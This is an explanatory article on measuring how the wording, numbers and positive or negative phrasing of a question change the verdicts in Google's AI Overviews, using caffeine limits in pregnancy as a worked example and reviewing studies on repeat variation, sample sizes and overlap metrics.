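# How rewording, changed numbers and positive or negative phrasing alter the answers in AI search boxes

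## AI answer boxes and what counts as a consistent answer

An AI answer box is a short answer that a language model writes and a search engine shows on its results page, usually above the links. Google's version, the AI Overview, is the most widely used and the most studied. The answer can change when someone words the question differently, changes a number in it, or asks whether something is unsafe rather than safe. Some of these changes are correct, since a larger dose may need a different answer. Others mean that two people who asked the same thing get opposite advice.

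In *Vivid example of how Google Search AI overviews*, Lauren Weinstein (2024) described a harmless case of opposite answers. Weinstein, who founded the PRIVACY Forum mailing list, asked Google twice, in almost identical words, whether Vasquez Rocks lies in Hollywood's thirty-mile zone. Vasquez Rocks is a park north of Los Angeles often used for filming, and the zone is the circle within which union rules treat a shoot as local work. The first answer was a definite yes. The second was an equally definite no, but it contradicted itself further down.

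The correct answer is that the park lies just inside the zone, a little under 29 miles in a straight line from the zone's centre at the crossing of Beverly and La Cienega boulevards. Weinstein reported only one answer to each wording, and a language model can give different answers to the identical question, so the small change in wording may not have caused the disagreement. Only repeated runs of both wordings could have shown whether it did.

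### How an answer box comes about

Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes a customised version of Gemini, the company's family of language models, that works with its older search systems. These are the ranking systems and the Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. Turning a user's question into a finished answer box takes roughly five steps, and the question's wording can affect the answer at nearly all of them.

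A search engine first decides whether to show an answer box at all. Google's stated policy is to show an AI Overview where it adds something to the ordinary results and the company has high confidence in its quality. Google tries to keep Overviews off highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and off searches for which the web holds little good information. It does not publish the exact criteria, so outsiders have to infer them from what appears. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending searches from a US location between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions, 9.5% of the others, and 13.7% overall.

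Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, found the same pattern in a different sample. They ran the same 12,000 searches in 2024 and 2025 across 243 countries. In 2025, an Overview appeared for 60% of questions, 37% of statements and 12% of navigational searches (those that look for a particular website). The two studies roughly agree on the rate for questions, but Aral and colleagues' overall rates are far higher than the 13.7% that Xu and colleagues found. This is probably because Xu and colleagues used trending searches, which include many bare names and events, while Aral and colleagues drew partly on collections of real questions.

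Neither comparison quite shows that turning a keyword search into a question makes a box about seven times as likely, because the questions and the keyword searches were about different things. People may type a football team's name as a keyword and a health worry as a full sentence. Still, a tester should expect that "caffeine pregnancy 150 mg" will sometimes return only links when "Is 150 mg of caffeine a day safe during pregnancy?" returns an answer. A missing box doesn't contradict that answer, but the tester should record it as a difference between the two wordings.

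If a box is going to appear, the model may first split the question into several searches, which Google calls query fan-out. Google's guide for website owners gives the example of "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", which might lead to searches for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. Google first described fan-out as a feature of AI Mode, its separate conversational search. Nikola Todorovic, a director at Google Search, explained on a company podcast covered by Search Engine Journal that AI Overviews use it too. The extra searches run in parallel, and the model then combines the results.

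Fan-out gives wording a lot of influence, because the model derives the extra searches from it. Asking whether caffeine is "safe" in pregnancy could plausibly lead to a search for the recommended limit, while asking whether it is "unsafe" could lead to a search for miscarriage risk. Both searches are reasonable, but they would return different pages, so the difference would exist before the model started writing the answer.

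Google's ranking systems then fetch pages from its index for the original question and the extra searches, and the model receives their content as material for its answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. Google tells website owners that its systems recognise synonyms and general meaning, so a page need not contain the searcher's exact words. That should reduce the effect of rewording at this step, but it can't remove the effect of having run different searches.

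A tester can't tell which pages the model used from the links below the box. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the web domains cited in Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. They interpret this as evidence of a source pool separate from Google's ordinary ranking. Fan-out alone would produce much the same pattern, since a page found through an extra search won't necessarily rank highly for the original one.

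The model then writes its answer piece by piece, computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software usually picks a token at random in proportion to those probabilities, so it doesn't always pick the most likely one. Suppose that, for a given question and a fixed set of pages, the model has a 60% chance of opening with "Yes" and a 40% chance of opening with "No". Two people who type the identical question will then get opposite openings with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. If a slight rewording lowers the chance of "Yes" to 55%, an answer to the original and an answer to the reworded version will have opposite openings with probability 0.49. It is therefore impossible to tell from a single pair of searches like Weinstein's whether the rewording changed the probabilities.

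The question's wording also directly affects the answer at this step, because the model's input includes the question, with any numbers in it, alongside the retrieved pages. If a page gives a limit of 200 mg and the user asked about 150 mg, the model has to compare the two figures correctly, and the page may not mention 150 mg. Using good pages makes the model less likely to invent facts, but it can still make this kind of mistake. Xu and colleagues found a minority of claims that the cited pages did not support.

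In the last step, the results page shows the answer with links to supporting pages, often hiding the rest of a long answer behind a "Show more" button. Schwartz (2026), in *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries*, reported in August that some Overviews now expand automatically and push the ordinary results down the page. How much text a reader sees matters for consistency. In Weinstein's second search, the main answer was a plain no, but the text after it made the answer confusing.

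The featured snippet, the older kind of answer box, quotes a passage from one web page. Rewording the question can change which passage appears, or whether one appears, but it can't change the words in the passage, which the reader can find on the source page. Two snippets may well contradict each other, but the contradiction is then between two passages that people wrote. An AI answer box can give contradictory answers based on the same pages, and sometimes it contradicts itself within a single answer, as with Vasquez Rocks.

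### How many people see AI Overviews, and which model writes them

Google says AI Overviews have more than 2.5 billion monthly active users, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. Aral and colleagues found that the feature spread from 7 countries in 2024 to 229 in 2025. France, Turkey, China and Cuba were among those without it in 2025, but Google's list of countries now includes Turkey.

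Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, told investors in July that Google had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience. Users can now ask a follow-up question from an Overview and continue in AI Mode, which keeps the earlier question as context. A follow-up is therefore a poor way to test a rewording, because the first question may influence the second answer.

The model has also changed more than once in a year. When Google introduced Gemini 3 in November 2025, it used software called a router to send only the hardest Overview questions to the new model, according to Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews*. Google made Gemini 3 the default for all Overviews in January 2026 (*Just ask anything*). On 12 November 2026, it announced Gemini 4 Hydrogen for Search worldwide (Stein, 2026, *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen*).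 Google uses this model for everyone in AI Mode but only for the hardest questions in AI Overviews (Southern, 2026, *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*).

That last detail suggests that more than one model is again answering questions in the same box. If so, wording could affect answers in another way, because a longer or more complicated version of a question might be classed as hard and sent to a different model from the short version. Nobody outside Google has shown that this happens, but the possibility is a reason to keep the versions in a test similar in length and complexity.

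Google presents the new model as a remedy for sensitivity to phrasing. Sood (2026), in *Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search with smarter answers*, reported that users should need less care with wording, and that Search should cope better with typing errors and with several requests in one question. Sood added "if everything works as promised" and cited no test. Even if Search gets better at working out what someone wants from a badly typed question, it may still give different verdicts on two well-formed versions of that question. Measurements from before November 2026, including those by Xu and colleagues and by Aral and colleagues, describe earlier models.

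### What each change should do to the answer

We can call an answer box inconsistent only if we know what it should have done. Caffeine in pregnancy is a useful example because answers can be checked against an official number. Britain's National Health Service advises pregnant women to have no more than 200 mg of caffeine a day. The European Food Safety Authority concluded in 2015 that up to 200 mg a day from all sources raises no safety concern for the unborn child. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists words its guidance slightly differently, as "less than" 200 mg.

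These bodies give advice, and some researchers would prefer pregnant women to avoid caffeine altogether. "Safe" in the test questions therefore means "within the common official limit". The starting point in the table is 150 mg.

| Change | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Is 150 mg of caffeine a day safe during pregnancy? | Yes, it is below the 200 mg limit |
| Rewording | Is it OK to have 150 mg of caffeine a day while pregnant? | Yes, it is below the 200 mg limit |
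| Reversed polarity | Is 150 mg of caffeine a day unsafe during pregnancy? | No, it is below the 200 mg limit |
| Number changed, limit not crossed | Is 180 mg of caffeine a day safe during pregnancy? | Yes, it is below the 200 mg limit |
| Number changed, limit crossed | Is 400 mg of caffeine a day safe during pregnancy? | No, it is above the 200 mg limit |

Rewording is the simplest case. It does not change the question's meaning, so the verdict and the fact supporting it should stay the same. The surrounding sentences can vary. For example, an Overview does not contradict itself by mentioning tea in response to one wording and chocolate in response to the other.

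Polarity means whether a question is phrased positively or negatively. Reversing it should turn yes into no while the stated fact stays the same, so comparing only the yes or no can mislead. Answering "yes" to both "Is it safe?" and "Is it unsafe?" is a contradiction, although the two answers look alike. Answering "no" to both is also a contradiction when a limit settles the matter, as it does for 150 mg. When the evidence is thin, however, someone might fairly answer "no" to both, meaning that the substance is not known to be either safe or unsafe. A tester who wants clear results should therefore choose questions that a known fact decides.

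When the number in a question changes, the answer should depend on which side of the threshold the number falls. If the safe limit is 200 mg a day, the answer to whether a daily dose is safe should be yes for every dose below 200 mg and no for every dose above it. As the dose rises, the answer may therefore switch once, from yes to no, and never back. Even someone who doesn't know the limit can tell that a no at 150 mg and a yes at 400 mg can't both be right. However, a box that returned yes at every dose would pass this test and still be dangerous, and detecting that error requires knowing the actual limit.

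The rule that a verdict should switch only once applies to questions with a single threshold. A vitamin can be harmful when the dose is too low or too high, so the verdict should switch twice as the dose increases.

Choosing the test values carefully avoids disputes later. Exactly 200 mg is a bad choice, because "no more than 200" permits it and "less than 200" doesn't. Values between 200 and 300 mg are also a problem. The World Health Organization recommends cutting down only for pregnant women who take more than 300 mg a day, so an Overview that relied on its guidance could treat 250 mg differently without misreading it. All these authorities agree that 400 mg a day is too much during pregnancy. That value is also a useful test because American and European food regulators regard it as acceptable for healthy adults in general, so the model may wrongly write yes if the retrieval step brings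 back pages about them.

### When a different answer is the right one

Google's 2025 guide warns that AI Mode may respond differently to "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?", and that the same can happen in Search, because the systems aim to return what is relevant to each person's request. This is a sound defence for the iguana questions, since one asks for advantages and the other for drawbacks, and both lists can be entirely true. It doesn't apply to "Is 150 mg safe?" and "Is 150 mg unsafe?", which ask about the same fact, or to Weinstein's two searches.

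Before calling two answers inconsistent, a tester has to establish that the two questions are the same. A workable check is to look for any circumstance in which their correct answers would differ. For example, "Are two mugs of coffee a day safe during pregnancy?" is not always equivalent to a question about 200 mg of caffeine. The National Health Service estimates that a mug of instant coffee contains about 100 mg of caffeine and a mug of filter coffee about 140 mg, so two mugs contain about 200 mg or 280 mg depending on the type of coffee, and the correct answers may differ. Leaving out "during pregnancy" or replacing "a day" with "at once" also changes the question.

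Consistency is harder to judge when a question assumes its own answer. "Why is 150 mg of caffeine a day unsafe during pregnancy?" assumes that this amount is unsafe, which contradicts official advice. A good reply would correct the assumption and give the limit. A reply that only listed the known risks of caffeine might be true and consistent with a statement that 150 mg is within the limit, yet the person who asked would come away believing the opposite. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* advises users to ask "multiple versions" of a question to get the best answers. That works well for the iguana example, but a pregnant woman who follows the advice and gets both a yes and a no about 150 mg still has to find the limit herself.

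## Collecting answers and measuring how much they vary by chance

Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, asked Google whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre. The AI Overview answered no. When they repeated the question word for word five minutes later, it answered yes, and it did so again a day later. If they had reworded the question between the first two searches, the rewording would have appeared to cause the change in the answer.

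A test of wording therefore needs a baseline for how often answers differ by chance, which comes from asking the identical question several times under the same conditions. Suppose every answer is "yes" or "no", and two wordings get a "yes" with probabilities p and q. An answer to the first wording and an answer to the second disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two answers to the first wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two answers to the second with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these two repeat rates from the disagreement between wordings leaves (p − q)².

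With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, answers to the two wordings disagree 42% of the time. Repeated answers to the same wording disagree 33% of the time on average, so most of the disagreement is chance and the change in wording adds only 9 percentage points.

### Choosing the questions

In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 of their 11,500 test searches from ORCAS, a public collection of real searches, and another 1,000 from Natural Questions, a collection of questions people typed into Google. Real searches show how an answer box handles people's own questions and wording, but they rarely come in matched sets. Nobody is likely to have typed the caffeine question at 150, 180 and 400 mg, once with "safe" and once with "unsafe", so a tester has to write most of the versions.

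A reasonable compromise is to start from a real question and write variants of it. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) studied 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy. The researchers wrote versions of yes-or-no questions that differed in sentiment, and kept a question only if all three versions were realistic searches.

Invented questions may make a product's answers look more stable than they are. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, repeatedly sent 200 questions to three chatbots. The 50 questions the researchers wrote themselves got more stable answers than the 150 from existing collections, by 0.13 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference remained after they allowed for topic, subjectivity and several other features, so the reason is unclear.

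Their results also give a reason to avoid small question sets. Differences between individual questions accounted for about two thirds of the variation in stability, whereas topic, chatbot and country together accounted for less than 5%. Two sets of ten questions about medicines could therefore easily give different results.

### Browser, paid search service or developer access

The most direct way to collect answers is to program a browser. Xu and colleagues had Chrome open a new profile for each search, without cookies or history, and type the question one character at a time with irregular pauses, to make Google less likely to detect a robot. The program waited for the page to finish loading and clicked "Show more" before saving the text. When Google asked for proof that the visitor was human, the program put the search back in the queue, up to 20 times.

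Grossman and colleagues instead used SerpApi, a commercial service that runs a Google search for a chosen place and type of device and returns the results page as data. This takes much less work, but it puts another company between the tester and Google.

Developers can also pay for direct access to Gemini, with or without web search, but this is a poor substitute for the product people use. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) sent the same shopping questions to Gemini's website and, a fraction of a second later, to its developer interface. On average, the two answers shared only 14.8% of their source websites, compared with 29.8% for two answers from Gemini's website. The researchers tried to match the models but couldn't confirm that everything else was the same. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews and Gemini's developer interface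 shared about 11% of their sources.

The paid search service, SerpApi, did much better when Grossman and colleagues checked it against manual browsing. They ran 100 searches by hand in a signed-in Chrome browser on one researcher's laptop, while SerpApi ran the same searches from two cities. They then compared the sources using ranking overlap, a score from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to agreement at the top of the list. For AI Overviews, the score was 0.67 both between two SerpApi collections and between SerpApi and the manual searches. For ordinary results, the scores were 0.81 and 0.79 respectively. The sources therefore differed about as much between SerpApi and a person as between two SerpApi runs. The check covered sources and not verdicts, but it is good evidence that SerpApi was returning real results at the time.

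This may no longer be true. According to Nozzle's *Google Plays Dumb* (October 2026), Google sometimes gives rank trackers (programs that record which websites appear for a search) a page whose ordinary results match only part of the query. On 30 September, a search for "easy strawberry jam" returned pages about a television series called *Easy*, although the results page's title still showed the full query. In Nozzle's analysis of 248 million results pages, 13.9% of searches from 16 September onwards had this fault on the first or second page, compared with 0.06% before. The share peaked at 39.9% on 28 September. For most of the second half of September, the fault was nearly always on the second page, after a normal first page.

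Nozzle sells search-ranking data, so it sees enough pages to notice such a problem, but it also has a commercial interest in how people judge the reliability of tracking data. Nozzle's findings don't contradict those of Grossman and colleagues, who published in April, before the September surge. Nozzle's findings also don't show that Google alters AI Overviews for trackers. In the jam example, the Overview still gave a recipe for strawberry jam. The problem most immediately threatens tests that use ordinary results as a comparison, because a page about the wrong subject would make ordinary search look far less stable than it is.

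A tester can deal with both findings by repeating the manual check during the test. On each collection day, someone should run a sample of the questions by hand, and the manual and automated answers should agree about as often as two automated answers do. The tester should also check that the ordinary results are about the whole question. Any rule for discarding faulty pages must be set before anyone looks at the verdicts and must apply equally to every wording.

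### Location, device and signed-in status

Grossman and colleagues used the same sample size, 100 questions, to measure the effect of place and device. They collected results for phones and desktop computers in Austin, Texas and Newark, New Jersey, with two simultaneous runs for each combination of device and city. The table gives the average ranking overlap between the sources in two runs.

| What differed between the two runs | AI Overviews | Ordinary results |
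|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| City | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Device | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| City and device | 0.53 | 0.77 |

The first row is the baseline, and it is already well short of 1 for AI Overviews. It is the figure to compare with the overlap of 0.49 that the same researchers found after making small edits to a question. Moving between cities made almost no difference, but changing the device lowered the AI Overview score by 0.16, partly because Overviews cited more sources on phones (10.4 on average) than on desktop computers (9.4). A tester who tried one wording on a phone and the other on a laptop could therefore find a difference about as large as a small edit produces.

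We can learn little about differences between countries from two American cities. When Kirsten and colleagues sent the same English searches from the United States and Germany, AI Overviews appeared for 81% of them in the United States and 65% in Germany. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that switching between the same two countries changed the answers of the chatbots they tested little on average, but had a noticeable effect on at least one chatbot for about one question in six.

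Being signed in may make repeats slightly more alike. Two sets of manual searches from the signed-in browser had an overlap of 0.73 for AI Overviews and 0.89 for ordinary results, compared with 0.69 and 0.86 in the automated runs, but one person's account is too little to establish an effect. A signed-out browser with no history is the safest choice for testing wording because earlier searches can't influence later ones. However, the results will only show what someone without a search history sees, and results for two people with long histories could differ more.

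### Timing the searches

Answers also vary because the web and the model change. Kirsten and colleagues repeated their searches after about two months and found that only 18% of the pages cited in AI Overviews appeared in both runs, compared with 45% for ordinary results. Google changed its model on 12 November 2026, so anyone who tested one wording before that date and the other after it may have been comparing two models.

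Over a single day, answers vary much more by chance than because time has passed. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode 32 questions every day for about six weeks, with some gaps. Depending on the subject, answers from consecutive days shared 34% to 42% of their sources. When the researchers repeated the questions up to ten times within 24 hours, the answers shared 32% to 43%.

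They could make this comparison only because they had repeats from the same day. Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026) proved in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* that one search a day cannot separate chance from real change, however many days the test lasts. Suppose one engine shows each source in a stable pool 60% of the time. A second engine shows each available source 75% of the time, but a random fifth of its pool is unavailable on any given day. Since 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, a daily search gives the same pattern for both. A second search on the same day separates them, because a source that appeared in the first search has a 60% chance of reappearing with the first engine and a 75% chance with the second.

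Mehri and colleagues, whose company sells measurements of this kind, also tested AI Overviews directly. They collected results for 100 commercial searches three times a day on six days in July 2026. Two identical searches on the same day had about two thirds of their cited pages in common.

The best procedure is to collect answers in passes, asking every wording once per pass in a new random order, so that a change in the model or the news affects all the wordings alike. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked 117 real shopping questions, in their original spelling, in three passes and reshuffled them each time. The median time between repeats of a question in AI Overviews was 2.5 hours.

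The time between repeated searches matters because Google or the paid service may store an answer and return it again, making the answers look too consistent. Results from Kirsten and colleagues hint at this. In one series, repeated AI Overviews shared half their words after five minutes but only a fifth after a day. In a second series, the overlap fell less, from 47% to 36%. Changes on the web could also explain some of the decline.

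If each wording is tested on a different day, asking more questions does not remove the error caused by differences between days. Mehri and colleagues simulated a study in which something about each day affected every question, but the margins of error did not account for it. With 25 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 76% of the time. With 1,600 questions, this fell to 16%, because the larger sample narrowed the intervals around an estimate that was still wrong.

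### Recording when no box appears

Each search can end in a box with a verdict, a box without a clear verdict, a page without a box, or a failed collection. Testers need to distinguish the last two, because if a program records a page that failed to load as a missing box, the answer will seem to disappear and then return. A program can also fail to read a box on a page that does load. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recovered usable AI Overview text from 134 of 351 searches, but the other 217 may include some where the program couldn't read a box that was on the page.

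The opposite mistake is to count a box that no reader saw. In April 2025, *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* found that Google sometimes withheld an Overview that was present in the page's code. In seven of their searches, Xu and colleagues found a hidden message that no Overview was available. A screenshot saved with each page shows the tester whether the box was visible.

Leaving out searches that return no box can hide a large effect of wording. Suppose a tester searches each of two wordings 20 times. The first returns 18 boxes and the second 8, and all 26 say "yes". The verdicts agree perfectly, but readers get an answer 90% of the time with the first wording and only 40% with the second. The report should therefore include both how often a box appeared and what it said.

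A box's presence is much more stable than its text. Xu and colleagues compared 17,867 pairs of identical searches from different days, and the pairs agreed on whether an Overview appeared 95.9% of the time. Even unrelated searches would agree about 76% of the time, because only 13.7% of searches returned an Overview. When both searches in a pair returned one, the texts were identical in only 0.06% of pairs.

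Because the presence of an Overview is so stable, a difference between wordings is easier to detect. Grossman and colleagues had Gemini turn their 1,000 Natural Questions into keywords, and the share with an Overview fell from 86.2% to 76.5%. This gap is much smaller than the sevenfold one Xu and colleagues reported, and here both versions of each query were about the same thing.

### How much answers vary when nothing changes

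The most useful result for AI Overviews is how often the verdict changes, because two answers can cite different sources and still give the same advice. Kirsten and colleagues took 209 yes-or-no questions from a collection of real chatbot conversations and asked each one at the start, after five minutes and after 24 hours. A language model classified each answer as affirmative, negative or mixed. In one series, the classification of AI Overviews changed for 17% of questions after five minutes and 16% after a day. In another, the figures were 11% and 17%.

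These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary searches. The researchers kept only questions for which another model estimated the chance of a "yes" at between 40% and 60%, so they were testing close calls. They also counted changes from "yes" to "mixed", although those two answers may not contradict each other. Still, a verdict can reverse even on a plain matter of geography, as it did for the Soria question.

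Random word choice causes only part of the variation. For some of the other products, Kirsten and colleagues could set the temperature, which controls that randomness, to zero. Between 9% and 28% of verdicts still changed, depending on the product and the delay. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) points out that the search index and the pages the system retrieves from it can still change at a temperature of zero.

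Answers to questions that ask for a list can vary in more ways. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues collected 60,000 responses from the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026, asking each question 50 times per chatbot in each of two countries. Two answers to the same question named different first items 32% of the time. In about four out of ten of those cases, each list still contained the other's first item. For AI Overviews, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that two answers to the same shopping question shared about 42% of their recommended products. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because they counted different names for the same product as different products.

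Stable answers can still be wrong or incomplete. When Busch-Geertsema and colleagues asked for three folk sports from Karnataka, in India, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala first in every answer. Perplexity listed the same three sports every time, and Kambala was not among them. Someone who repeated the question in only one of these tools would have seen nothing unusual about its first choice.

Average figures can also describe answers that hardly ever occur. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, sent 10,000 questions three times, about five hours apart, to Reddit Answers, which writes answers from posts on Reddit. For questions from large communities, 41.8% of pairs of answers used exactly the same posts, while the rest had a median overlap of only 26%. For questions from smaller communities, only 24.6% of pairs used the same posts.

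Almost all of this variation came from retrieval. In the large-community group, when two runs found the same posts, their answers were nearly identical 89.6% of the time. When the posts differed, the answers were nearly identical in only one of 8,657 pairs. For 99.5% of questions, either all three runs ended in a refusal or none did.

Consistent retrieval may not be enough to make answer boxes in general consistent. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that chatbot answers with more sources in common were only slightly more alike. Even pairs of ChatGPT answers based on the same search query and citing the same websites had an average ranking overlap of 0.82. However, outsiders can see only some of the pages that a chatbot reads, so hidden differences in retrieval may explain part of the gap. Reddit Answers shows why it helps testers to look at the whole spread of repeat results as well as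 the average, because a product that gives one of two stock answers needs a different description from one that varies a little every time.

### How many runs a test needs

The number of runs depends mainly on the size of the difference that the tester wants to detect. Suppose one wording gets "yes" 90% of the time and another 60%. The usual standard accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, in either direction, and requires an 80% chance of finding a real one. On the normal approximation, these two requirements contribute 1.96 and 0.84 to the formula for the number of runs per wording:

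n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, this is 7.84 × 0.33 ÷ 0.09, or about 29 runs of each wording. The approximation slightly underestimates the number needed for samples this small, and a calculation that corrects for this gives about 38. Smaller differences take many more runs. Telling 90% from 80% takes about 196 runs per wording. Telling 60% from 55%, the slight change used earlier to illustrate Weinstein's two searches, takes about 1,530.

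Very small samples can't establish that an answer is stable. Mehri and colleagues calculate that an outcome that never occurs in three runs may still have a true probability as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Three "yes" answers out of three are therefore compatible with a search box that usually answers "no". After 29 matching answers, the upper limit on the probability of a different answer falls to about 10%.

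Schulte and colleagues suggest seven or eight runs as a starting point for tracking brands and sources. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues tested that advice on the first item in a list. Eight runs almost always identified the item that most often came first when it led the next most frequent by at least 40 percentage points. When the lead was 10 points or less, eight runs identified it only about half the time, and 25 runs did so 60% of the time.

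No single number of runs suits every question, so a short pilot is useful. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) gives a rule for comparing the average results of different questions. The tester uses the pilot to estimate the variance between repeats of the same question and the variance between questions. Dividing the first by the second and multiplying by four gives the number of runs needed for a reliability of 0.80, meaning that 80% of the variance in the measured averages reflects real differences between questions. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* recommends continuing until the margin of error is narrow enough for the decision, which is sound if the tester sets the required margin beforehand. Checking after every run and stopping as soon as a difference looks significant would produce many false positives.

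Running one question many times doesn't show how an answer box handles other questions. A general claim about the box is better supported by asking many questions a few times each and treating the question as the unit of analysis. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a study of health answers from language models, does this with three runs per condition. Applied to two wordings, its method gives nine comparisons between wordings for each question and three comparisons within each wording. The tester subtracts the average agreement within wordings from the average agreement between them, then tests whether the differences are consistently below zero across questions. A hundred questions in two wordings would take 600 searches. The same number of searches would allow 30 runs per wording for ten questions. That is roughly enough runs to tell 90% from 60% for each question, but ten questions are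 too few to describe the answer box as a whole.

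## Scoring whether two answers agree

Suppose an AI Overview answers one wording of the caffeine question with "150 mg of caffeine a day is safe during pregnancy" and another with "150 mg of caffeine a day is not safe during pregnancy". These answers contradict each other, but most of the measures that researchers run on thousands of saved answers would rate them as nearly identical, because they compare links, words or subject matter. Such measures are easy to run and useful for other purposes, but to calculate a contradiction rate, a person or a model has to work out what each answer claims.

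### Overlap of cited sources

The easiest things to compare are the links. Jaccard similarity divides the number of sources that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either:

J = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

Say one AI Overview cites the National Health Service (NHS), the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists and the European Food Safety Authority. Another cites the NHS, the European Food Safety Authority and the World Health Organization. Two of the four different sources appear in both lists, so the Jaccard similarity (J) is 0.5.

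Jaccard similarity ignores order, although readers are more likely to notice the first link than the tenth. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, proposed rank-biased overlap (RBO) to take order into account. At each depth d, it uses the agreement A_d, which is the share of the first d sources that the two lists have in common. It then takes a weighted average over all depths:

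RBO = (1 − w) × (A₁ + wA₂ + w²A₃ + …)

The persistence w, which most papers call p, lies between 0 and 1 and controls how quickly the weights fall. A small value puts most of the weight on the top of the list (*The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, 2024). Grossman et al. and Schulte et al. both used 0.9.

The formula continues to infinite depth, but an Overview cites only about ten pages. In the example, the agreements at the three depths are 1, 1/2 and 2/3. Stopping at the third source gives 0.1 × (1 + 0.45 + 0.54), or 0.20. Even two identical lists of three sources would score only 0.27, because this method counts everything below the third source as disagreement. Webber and colleagues also describe a score extrapolated by assuming that the agreement stays at its last value. That adds 2/3 × 0.9³, or 0.49, for a total of 0.69. If the NHS and the World Health Organization swapped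 places in the second list, the extrapolated score would fall to 0.54, while J would still be 0.5.

Some published RBO scores can't be compared because they come from different versions of the measure. Schulte and colleagues stopped the calculation at the end of the shorter list, so two identical lists of five sources would score 0.41. Their day-to-day RBO scores (0.21 to 0.26) were lower than their Jaccard scores (0.34 to 0.42), which they took as a sign that the order of sources changes as well as the sources themselves. That may be true, but stopping early would lower the RBO scores even if the order never changed. Grossman and colleagues must have used a version without this limit, because their ordinary search results scored 0.86 with fewer than nine sources per list on average, and the version that stops early can't exceed about 0.6 for lists that short.

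A tester also needs a rule for empty source lists. Schulte and colleagues left out pairs in which neither answer cited anything, since counting them as perfect agreement would inflate the average. They scored a pair as zero if only one answer had sources. That zero is reasonable for tracking sources, but in a test of wording it would count a missing box as total disagreement.

Source overlap is more useful for finding out why two answers differ than for deciding whether they do, because two answers can cite the same NHS page and disagree about 150 mg, or cite entirely different pages and agree. When Grossman and colleagues made small edits to questions, source overlap had a correlation of 0.62 with word overlap, so it accounted for about 38% of the variation in word overlap.

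### Overlap of words and similarity of meaning

Jaccard similarity can also be calculated on words. "150 mg of caffeine a day is safe during pregnancy" contains ten different words. Adding "not" makes eleven, of which the two sentences share ten, so J = 0.91. Replacing "safe" with "unsafe" instead gives 9/11, or 0.82. The sentence "Yes, that amount falls below the recommended 200 mg limit for expectant mothers" agrees with the original but shares only the word "mg" with it, so J is 0.05. A tester who treated low overlap as a sign of contradiction would misjudge all three pairs.

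People usually reverse a statement by adding or swapping a word, but they replace most of the words when they restate it. In the test sentences from *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), reversed instructions had an average word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, compared with about 0.06 for faithful rewrites.

Embeddings are meant to solve this problem. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

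cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|)

The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Embeddings capture the relation between "expectant mothers" and "pregnancy", but the vectors for a sentence and its negation are usually close together too, because both are about the same subject.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested nine models on the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Eight gave its negation a higher similarity score than a paraphrase that people had rated almost equivalent, and the ninth scored the two equally. The negation scored between 0.93 and 0.97. The models did better on a larger collection of sentence pairs. When people had rated a sentence and its paraphrase as very similar, the paraphrase scored higher than the negation in 77% of cases.

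Frias examined a check in a working system that compared rewritten instructions with the originals and was meant to flag any rewrite whose cosine similarity fell below 0.60. It flagged none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. Changed quantities and units were among the errors it handled worst, so this method may be unreliable for comparing answers about doses. Frias also tested a ready-made grader that accepts an answer if its cosine similarity to the correct one is at least 0.8. It accepted between 43% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the embedding model.

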